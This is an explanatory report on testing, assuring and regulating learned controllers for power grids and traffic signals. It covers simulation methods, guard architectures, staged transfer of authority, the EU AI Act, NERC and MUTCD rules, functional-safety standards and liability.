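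Developers may also have trained the policy on the best-known incidents, so a good result on those incidents could reflect memorization. An independent team can withhold some incidents from the developers for the final test.

### Simulating the rare cases

Simulation can run much faster than real time, which helps most when decisions are infrequent. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, testing to the aviation target would take over a million years for software that receives ten inputs a second and 1.3 years for software that receives one input a day.

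A controller that plans redispatch once a day makes about 3,650 plans in ten years. To support a rate below one serious failure in ten years, it has to run for about 10,950 simulated days without a serious failure. If each simulated day takes a minute, the test takes less than eight days. But the simulated days have to differ in realistic ways. Weather records go back 30 years, but most solar panels and car chargers are newer than that, so engineers have to model them. Each run also has to be long enough for slow problems to appear. Malik's tests of a shielded grid controller stopped after less than 17 simulated hours, so they couldn't reveal a problem that takes two days to develop.

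Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very extensive testing feasible, and that the main doubt is now about the test software. If the program that checks the results can't detect a certain type of overload, a million more runs won't reveal it. Tests on physical equipment can expose some of these errors. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes AI-EFFECT, a test facility for energy AI with sites in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands and Portugal. The Danish site will test AI on both simulated and physical energy systems.

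Simulation can also concentrate on rare events. One method, importance sampling, makes them more frequent than they really are and then corrects for this. Suppose two important lines fail together on one day in 10,000. Engineers raise the frequency to one day in ten, so 1,000 simulated days contain about 100 double failures instead of probably none. If the controller fails to keep the grid within its limits in five of those 100 cases, the estimated failure rate is

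5/100 × 1/10,000 = 5 in a million days

or about once in 550 years. Another method, called splitting, suits failures that build up gradually. Whenever a simulated line passes, say, 80% of its limit, the program makes many copies of that moment and continues each with different random events. If one run in ten reaches 80% and one copy in 50 goes on to an overload, the probability of an overload is 1 in 500.

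An importance sampling estimate depends directly on the assumed frequency of the event. If the two lines share a route and a storm can bring down both, they might actually fail together on one day in 500. The controller's failure rate would then be once in 27 years. Neither method covers an event that the simulator leaves out.

### Tests designed to cause trouble

A stress test deliberately changes grid or traffic conditions, without trying to match how often those conditions occur in practice. Kwesiga and colleagues ran one by moving a trained signal policy to a very different traffic pattern. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues trained a simulated delivery vehicle to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or staying too long in unsafe zones. A separate verification team tested it from random starting positions, then stress-tested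 it from positions close to the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | No more than 20 steps | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle | No more than 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle passes the random tests but fails two requirements in the targeted ones, and they advise returning to an earlier stage of development. The time in unsafe zones supports this conclusion. The success rates are less clear. Their margins of error are about 4 percentage points for the random tests and 6 for the targeted ones, so the true rate in either case could be just above or just below 60%. The unsafe-zone requirement also sets a limit for each trip, and many trips could have exceeded 20 steps even though the average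 was 15.5.

A stress test is useful for deciding under what conditions the controller may operate. For example, if a signal policy does well until left turns exceed 30% of traffic, the city can have the fallback take over at 25%. The test doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often the artificial conditions would occur.

### Proving the guard instead of the policy

A well-tested guard reduces the evidence needed about the policy. If the policy's dangerous proposals are unrelated to flaws in the guard, then

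expected rate of harm ≤ rate of dangerous proposals × probability that the guard is flawed

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how a suitable architecture can reduce the reliability calculation to simple multiplication. Suppose a policy spends three months in shadow mode without making a dangerous proposal, which supports the claim that it makes fewer than one a month. If engineers are 99% sure that the guard has no flaw, the expected rate of harm is below one event every 100 months, or a little over eight years. Supporting the same claim without the guard would take 25 years of testing.

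However, the 99% figure is a judgement, and it has to cover the guard's sensors, grid model and list of limits as well as its code. If the guard is flawed, harm could occur as often as once a month.

Salako and Zhao's work gives another reason to keep the guard simple. If software might contain no faults, as a basic nuclear protection system might, further clean tests don't eventually lower confidence even in their worst case, and confidence levels off below certainty. Few engineers would claim that a large neural network might be faultless.

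### Handing over in steps

No single test method is enough, so engineers usually combine several and extend a controller's authority gradually. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends offline tests, simulated stress tests, replay on a digital copy of the system, shadow mode and then a small live deployment with guardrails. Full deployment follows only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the switch back to the previous controller.

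Wang and colleagues kept their first live trial of a traffic signal optimiser in Chattanooga narrow. It ran at four junctions for two hours a day, and the software could change only how long each phase stayed green. A display showed the sensor readings so that engineers could compare them with the camera pictures. An extra camera watched a motorway exit in case the queue reached the motorway.

The table below applies this approach to the five steps of authority. The order of the steps, the small area, the restriction to one type of action and the live supervision follow published practice, but the thresholds and trial periods are proposals.

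| Step | Entry criteria | Limits and trial period | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline study | Written limits, a fallback and a test plan | Simulated and recorded data only | – |
| Shadow mode | The controller passes targeted tests that its developers haven't seen | No output reaches the equipment; three months | Outputs arrive late, or sensors fail more often than the tests assumed |
| Advisory mode | Engineers can explain every proposal that the guard rejected | One district and one type of action; three months | Staff approve more than one in ten faulty proposals in exercises |
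| Closed loop, person watching | The fallback has worked in live tests | Small changes at a few sites in staffed hours; one year, to include every season | The controller breaks a limit, the fallback fails, or results are worse than before |
| Closed loop, nobody watching | No serious failure during that year | The same actions and conditions as in the trial; new sites in small batches | Any of the above, or a change to the policy, sensors or network |

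Engineers should count a bad action during a trial as a controller failure even if a supervisor cancels it. Otherwise, a clean record reflects the combined performance of the controller and the supervisor, even though the next step removes the supervisor.

Even a full year in closed loop supports only a claim of fewer than three serious failures a year. The last step is therefore easy to justify for small changes to green times, where failures do little harm. For switching substations, where one bad order can overload a line at once, the trial alone isn't enough evidence. The company would also need a proven guard, or a cap on each action that keeps a wrong one harmless. Littlewood and Strigini describe the alternative of accepting a less strict requirement early in a system's life. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can't settle.

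Stepping back to a lower level of authority, such as advisory mode, is a longer-term change than switching to the fallback, which takes seconds. It lasts until engineers have found the cause of the problem and gathered new evidence. It also requires staff, so a grid company that has cut its control-room shifts because the software no longer needs operators' approval can't return to advisory mode the next day.

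Grid companies have made few transfers of authority to learned controllers so far, and tools such as TenneT's GridOptions still only advise. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, the European project behind the AINETUS assistant treats the move from simulation to real operation as a separate use case.

In North America, procedure is another obstacle to field testing. NERC's *New Technology Enablement and Field Testing* (2024) says that a company can get an official field test approved only after it has an approved request to write or change a reliability standard. The company therefore has to identify the gap in the standards before it can run the test that could reveal it. The paper proposes more flexible regional trials, which would cover AI, but the proposal is only a high-level concept.

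### Two assurance cases

An assurance case combines different kinds of evidence to support a claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. This is useful because test statistics alone seldom show whether a system is safe enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that even IEC 61508, a safety standard that recommends statistical testing, acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

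The University of York has published a method for software that learns. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide templates for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. Imrie and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning in six stages:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learned part.
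2. Translate these into requirements that developers can build and test against.
3. Write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. An independent team writes the last of these and keeps it from the developers.
4. Train candidate policies and choose one using the internal tests.
5. Have the independent team check that policy against its own plan.
6. Test the policy inside the complete system, and log the sequence of events whenever it misbehaves.

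The third stage differs most from the original method because an RL policy creates its own data by acting, whereas ordinary machine learning starts from a fixed dataset. The data requirements therefore apply to the simulator and the training scenarios. The log in the last stage covers sequences of actions because a single action may look harmless. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could earn a high reward but damage its cargo.

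A simple case for transferring authority at one junction might start with the claim that a learned controller can set green times there unsupervised, with no more risk than the current actuated control.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting movements never have green together | Proof of the action mask and tests of the conflict monitor | Somebody may have entered the junction's layout wrongly |
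| Nobody waits longer than two minutes | Tests of a maximum-wait rule on every sequence of phases | Cameras may miss a pedestrian in rain or darkness |
| Actuated control takes over within seconds of a fault | Monthly switches to it on the street | A wired detector may fail between two switches |

The cameras are the weakest part of the system. If they miss a pedestrian, neither the policy nor the maximum-wait rule reacts, and the records show no long wait. The city could solve this by giving pedestrians a green light at fixed intervals whether or not the cameras detect anyone, which would delay drivers somewhat.

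For redispatch, the claim might be that a controller can order up to 50 megawatts from batteries in one region, without approval, to relieve overloaded lines.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Every order respects the N-1 rule | The guard calculates the flows after each listed failure | The estimate of the grid's present state may be wrong |
| A wrong order can't start a cascade | Simulations of 50 megawatts in the worst direction on the most heavily loaded days | Real protection relays may have different settings from the simulated ones |
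| Operators can take over before the batteries run out | Exercises with failed alarms | Operators may be out of practice |

The 50-megawatt cap does much to justify the transfer of authority, because it lets engineers test the worst possible order without knowing how likely the policy is to give it. The weakest part of the system is the estimate of the grid's state. The guard relies on this estimate for every order, and more testing of the policy would not improve it. The company could require separate measurements of line current to agree with the estimate before any order takes effect.

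Each case also depends on its list of claims being correct and complete. The York method assumes the system's safety requirements are correct and relies on the wider safety case to justify them. If nobody had thought of the two-minute limit, the evidence for the junction would still look complete.

### What retraining does to old evidence

Retraining can change all the weights in a network, so the new policy may behave differently in situations that the old one handled without failure. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours starts again. If engineers retrain a controller every month, its record never exceeds a month, and a month without serious failures only supports the claim that they happen less than once every ten days. A policy that keeps learning while in use has hardly any record for its current version.

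Engineers use reliability growth models to carry evidence over from one version of a program to the next. The models fit a curve to the failures found and repaired so far. Butler and Finelli give data from one program whose failure rate fell from 0.26% of inputs after three repairs to 0.08% after six. The models assume that this trend continues, which is plausible if each repair removes one bug and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. But retraining a learned controller may remove one fault and introduce several others.

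A more promising approach is to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. Salako and Zhao describe earlier work that uses such arguments to transfer some confidence to a replacement system. Engineers could run both policies on the same recorded data and study every case in which they differ. If the policies differed on one decision in 1,000 on Interstate 24, there would be about 70,000 cases a year, so software would have to group them before engineers could study them. But two policies that agree on ordinary days may differ in an ice storm, and the recordings may not include one.

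When a policy is updated, earlier proofs and tests of the guard, fallback and sensors still apply if those parts are unchanged and the results didn't depend on how the old policy behaved. Engineers can rerun all the simulated tests overnight, but they need some new scenarios each time because developers gradually adjust a policy to tests they know. After that, a shorter period in shadow mode and at a few sites may be enough for a small change, but a new reward or a new type of action needs the full sequence.

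Old evidence also loses value when the policy stays the same. A new housing estate changes the traffic at a junction, and a new power line changes the flows across a region, so the clean record comes from conditions that no longer exist. A company that avoids retraining to keep its evidence valid still has to check regularly that current inputs resemble those in the tests.

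## What standards, regulators and laws require

Most of the testing a careful company would do is voluntary today. Binding rules mainly concern results, such as keeping the grid secure after a failure and never giving a green light to conflicting traffic, and they apply whether a person, an optimiser or a trained policy made the decision. Rules about learned controllers themselves are newer, and the European Union's detailed ones won't apply to power grids and road traffic until December 2027.

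### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI "intended to be used as safety components" in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. A trained policy counts as AI under the Act because it infers from its inputs what to do. The preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as a conflict monitor.

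These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* lists critical infrastructure among the uses affected. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The changes listed for 2 December 2026 in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, concern new prohibitions and AI-generated media.

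Systems already on the market when the duties start are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier could therefore sell a signal controller in November 2027 and avoid most of the duties for years. The 2024 text set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, which would include many traffic controllers.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risk for as long as the system is in use. They must identify and reduce foreseeable dangers, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. For a signal controller, one threshold could be the longest time a pedestrian may wait.

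The Act requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The supplier must also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Oversight only has to match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy, so the Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. A city could probably comply by setting limits in advance and providing an off switch, as long as a working fallback takes over, but this wouldn't ensure that someone used the switch in time.

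Robustness means coping with faults, errors and manipulated data, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it. If a system keeps learning in use, its supplier must limit feedback loops, in which the system's flawed outputs distort what it learns next.

None of these duties specifies a failure rate or a minimum length of testing. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and their delays were a main reason for the postponement. Suppliers of grid and traffic systems assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

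Under the Act, retraining requires a new assessment if it amounts to a substantial modification, but changes that the supplier planned and documented in the first assessment are exempt. A supplier that wants to retrain every month should therefore describe the procedure and its limits in that first assessment. Each retrained policy will still lack a record of its own, which makes its safety harder to establish statistically.

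### A flow optimiser behind an independent guard

A learned controller might choose which road gets a green light next, with reducing delay as its only stated purpose. A separate unit programmed by engineers would enforce minimum green and clearance times and block conflicting green signals. It isn't obvious whether the controller is a safety component.

Under the 2024 text, a component counts as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. Here the guard performs the safety function, so whether the learned controller counts depends on which of its failures the guard doesn't cover. If the policy leaves a side street on red for twenty minutes, some drivers may run the light. If it lets a queue grow back onto a motorway, drivers will arrive at full speed behind stationary cars. A guard that checks only conflicts and minimum times won't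 prevent either failure. With a maximum red time and a detector for the motorway queue, the supplier would have a much better case that the controller isn't high-risk.

The preamble supports a narrower reading. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. A policy that chooses every green light is needed for the junction to function, so on this reading it wouldn't be a safety component, even with a poor guard. But a preamble only helps to interpret a law and can't override its definitions. Cooley lists scope clarifications among the 2026 changes, so a supplier has to check its case against the amended text.

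Other controllers are easier to classify. A European version of the Interstate 24 system would probably be high-risk, because its guards can't make up for a missed queue warning. A controller that relieves overloaded lines is probably high-risk too, because it directly protects the grid. One that only lowers dispatch costs, and whose actions must pass an independent N-1 check, is closer to the signal example.

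Keeping a person in charge doesn't alone take a system out of the high-risk category, because the Act covers recommendations as well as decisions. It exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work, but the supplier has to document why. A guard that uses a neural network would almost certainly be high-risk, while a hand-written one doesn't count as AI under the Act. This gives suppliers a reason to implement safety functions in simple conventional software, which many engineers would recommend anyway.

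### Grid rules written for human operators

In the United States, NERC's reliability standards become binding once the federal energy regulator approves them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. One standard requires grid companies to staff their real-time positions with people with a NERC certificate. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual and an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. Software can't hold the certificate, and its signals don't count as operating instructions, which other companies normally have to obey.

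These standards don't ban closed-loop control. Automatic generation control adjusts power plants every few seconds under them, while certified staff remain on duty. A learned controller could probably work the same way. But a company couldn't leave its control room empty, so the top level of VDE's scale, which has no operator, would require new standards.

Some other standards would affect a learned controller indirectly. Transmission operators must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, and they need a system that warns staff when the alarm software fails, which FirstEnergy's operators lacked in 2003. Companies must also authorise and document software changes on their more important control systems. Retraining would probably count as such a change, but the required checks concern cybersecurity and wouldn't show whether the retrained controller makes good decisions.

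NERC has also published white papers on AI in real-time operations and on field tests of new technology. The papers are advisory and don't change who must be in the control room.

Rules elsewhere make similar assumptions. The European Commission's 2017 grid regulation requires transmission companies to train and certify the staff who run the grid in real time. China's State Council regulation on grid dispatch, first issued in 1993, requires duty dispatchers to pass an assessment and hold a certificate. It also prohibits anyone from operating equipment under a dispatch centre's control without the duty dispatcher's permission, except in emergencies. An agent that stops hydropower units by itself, as the one in Xinchang may have done, is hard to reconcile with this rule unless a dispatcher can approve a whole class of actions in advance. The National Energy Administration's call for AI pilots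 doesn't settle who has authority over a command.

### Yellow lights that may not vary

US federal regulations make the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices the national standard for signs and signals on public roads. Road agencies must follow statements labelled "standard", while those labelled "guidance" are recommendations that an engineer may depart from for good reason.

The manual restricts the signals drivers see more than how software chooses them. A learned controller may lengthen or shorten a green, but within the same timing plan the yellow may not vary from one cycle to the next and the all-red period may not shrink, though in some circumstances it may grow. Developers therefore have to keep these intervals out of the policy's control, as the separate logic unit did in Lemgo. The usual range of three to six seconds for yellow is guidance rather than a requirement.

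Posted speed limits must be multiples of 5 mph and must be set by law or by the responsible agency on the basis of an engineering study. The learned policy on Interstate 24 meets the first condition because it can choose only multiples of 10. The second is harder to apply because the policy chooses limits every 30 seconds, too often for a new study each time. An agency can study and approve the range of limits and the method for choosing among them, but the manual has no test for whether a trained network is an acceptable method.

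### Advice from nine security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most specific official advice on learned control. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine come from seven countries. Operational technology is the equipment and software that run physical processes, and the guidance explicitly includes systems that automate the flow of vehicles. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

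CISA largely favors software that advises operators. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. It advises companies to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation, test systems on separate equipment before live use, and include possible AI failures in their emergency plans.

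CISA also prefers designs that push data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access back into it. This suits a forecasting tool or a planner like GridOptions. It is harder to apply to VivaCity's cloud controller in Manchester, which had to send commands back to the street. Running the controller on a computer in the roadside cabinet would avoid this connection.

CISA's guidance creates no legal duty, but a court or regulator might use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. CISA acknowledges that existing international AI standards mostly suit office computing and that AI may not meet the safety certifications that infrastructure requires.

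A 2026 California bill, SB 1011, would limit the use of automated decision systems in some gas and electricity operations (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026). It would require that qualified staff be able to override or change a system's decisions, and it would require human review and approval for some uses.

### How functional-safety standards treat a neural network

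IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates and recommended development methods. For a level 2 function needed no more than once a year, the chance of failure each time it is needed must be below 1 in 100. If the function is needed more often, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years).

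These methods assume that engineers can specify what software should do and trace each requirement to the code, but a neural network has no line of code for each requirement. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a way of correcting faults and recommends against that use at levels 2 to 4.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, deals directly with learned components. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. The second needs extra methods to cover what those standards can't, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A small network might belong in the first class if engineers can check every output, while a large trained policy would probably need at least the extra methods of the second.

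The report also considers how a system uses the AI. A network may make decisions within the safety function, or it may have no part in that function but still affect it, for example by making the guard act more often. Engineers can treat the network as having no effect on safety only if they separate it well enough from the safety function.

This matters for any controller behind a guard. Suppose the guard misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If the old controller made one such request a year, the guard would miss one about every 1,000 years. If a learned controller makes one a day, the guard will miss one about every 2.7 years. Evidence that the guard was good enough for the old controller therefore doesn't apply to the learned one, even though the guard hasn't changed.

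ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a controller against it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to provide requirements, guidance and worked examples. Even with requirements, these standards fit a traffic signal cabinet better than a grid control room, because grid security depends on many companies and changing conditions as well as on the reliability of one device.

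### Seeking approval in Lemgo

Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Whitepaper KI4LSA* (2023) concludes that town administrations and a large share of the approving authorities were not yet ready to assess learned traffic signals. It describes workshops on whether five other German municipalities could use the system from the Lemgo project. They ranged in size from Soest, with about 47,000 people, to Bielefeld, with over 330,000.

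All five municipalities had staff who knew about traffic signals and could judge the system's benefits and limits in general terms, but none had in-house AI expertise or had ever run a project that used AI. The workshop checklist covered whether a town felt able to approve signal timings under AI control, and who was responsible for approving the AI together with the existing controller.

Germany's guidelines for traffic signals, RiLSA, didn't settle whether an authority should assess and approve a learned controller in the same way as a conventional signal program. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA also left the question open, and the towns asked for a version of the guidelines that covers AI. The project partly addressed this by requiring a separate safety function in every signal controller, like the logic unit in Lemgo. An authority could approve that function by familiar methods, but it would still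 have to decide whether the learned controller's choices within the limits it enforces were acceptable.

Approval in one place would also be of little use in another. The researchers expected each junction to need a newly trained network, because the junction's layout and surroundings affect what the policy has to learn. Training requires local traffic data, a simulation of the junction and a powerful computer, and the white paper describes the cost and technical difficulty as an obstacle for towns. Four of the five candidate junctions also had equipment from other manufacturers, which the project hadn't tested.

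The approval problem returns when traffic changes. The white paper recommends further training to keep the controller working well, but the project didn't study how to do this, so the paper could suggest only repeating the whole training sequence. It also says the system adapts by itself to changing traffic, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the controller responds optimally only to situations it has learned. If a city retrained the controller at each of its 200 junctions every two years, its approving authority would have to assess 100 new networks a year. Approving the training procedure and a standard set of tests would be more practical than examining every network from scratch.

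### Reconstructing a decision

Regulators need to know where utilities use AI before they can supervise it. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began auditing AI at gas, water and electric utilities, after finding that the extent of its use in the state's utilities "remains unclear", according to Utility Dive. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) links the audit to concern about new risks for critical infrastructure.

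The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says that utilities must describe their uses of AI twice a year and state whether each relies on classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days, or by mid-November. Utility Dive's examples include finding spare capacity for large new customers, analysing drone images of vegetation and spotting equipment problems early, all of which are far from closed-loop control. The reports could show whether any utility has gone further, but the reporting requirement doesn't limit what the software may do.

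It also doesn't show why a system acted as it did. Wilden, whose expert doubted that most utilities could work this out, reports that outputs nobody can audit are already holding back wider use. Existing record-keeping rules cover only parts of the problem:

| Source of the rule | What companies must or should record | Minimum period | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Automatic logs of events in high-risk systems | Generally six months | Binding from December 2027 |
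| NERC security standards | Logins and other security events on important control systems | 90 days | Binding |
| CISA | The AI's inputs, outputs and timestamps, under an identity separate from other users and machines | – | Advice |
| New York | AI uses and types of model, in two reports a year | – | Binding |

Good records for a small policy would take little storage. At 190,000 decisions a day and 100 bytes each, a year of inputs and outputs from the Interstate 24 controller would take up about 7 gigabytes. If engineers also keep every version of the policy and its guards, they can rerun any decision and see whether the policy or a guard chose the final speed limit. To investigate why it was chosen, they can change one input at a time and see when the limit changes.

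A language-model agent's decisions are much harder to reconstruct. The company would need the documents the agent read, the results of each program it used and the exact model version, which an outside supplier may have withdrawn. The agent may also give a different answer to the same input. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools can explain AI decisions well enough for operational technology.

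The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for a slow investigation. ENTSO-E's final report on the April 2025 blackout appeared in 2026, so a company that deleted its logs after six months might have lost them before investigators knew which ones mattered. A sensible company would preserve everything relevant as soon as an incident occurs.

### Who pays when a controller errs

A learned controller can't be liable, so any liability falls on a company, authority or person. In most places, which of them is liable depends on general law written without such controllers in mind.

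The EU's updated rules on defective products, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that the evidence makes likely. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise through updates or learning under their control. A city that substantially modifies a controller without the supplier's involvement, perhaps by retraining it, may legally become its manufacturer.

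The EU Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data. It doesn't cover production that a factory loses in a blackout or an hour that a driver loses in a queue. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, so negligence claims still depend on national law.

In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a public authority in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes Lemgo, liable without proof of fault after traffic signals failed in the worst way, showing green to conflicting traffic. The same reasoning should apply if a learned controller requested the greens. Liability is harder to assign for a crash at the end of an unnecessarily long queue, because every signal was legal and the drivers involved probably share the blame.

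Laws and supply contracts commonly limit what a grid company owes its customers after an outage. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), New York's highest court rejected a claim against the utility by a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout. The landlord, not the tenant, was the utility's customer for the lighting there, and the court didn't want to expose the utility to claims from millions of people. Replacing a human operator with a learned controller wouldn't by itself change that result.

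Regulators can penalise a grid company for breaching NERC's standards even if it blames a supplier. Their contract determines whether the company can recover the money from the supplier, and software suppliers usually try to cap their liability far below the cost of a blackout. CISA advises companies to agree on responsibilities before an incident, and to write security duties, support and audit rights into their contracts with cloud suppliers.

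The responsibility of individual staff is less clear. An operator who approves a switching plan may have to justify that decision. A supervisor with half a minute to spot a bad command among hundreds has much less chance to prevent it, yet may be the only person named in the log. None of the grid and traffic rules discussed here sets a minimum time for a person to intervene or a maximum number of junctions one person may supervise.
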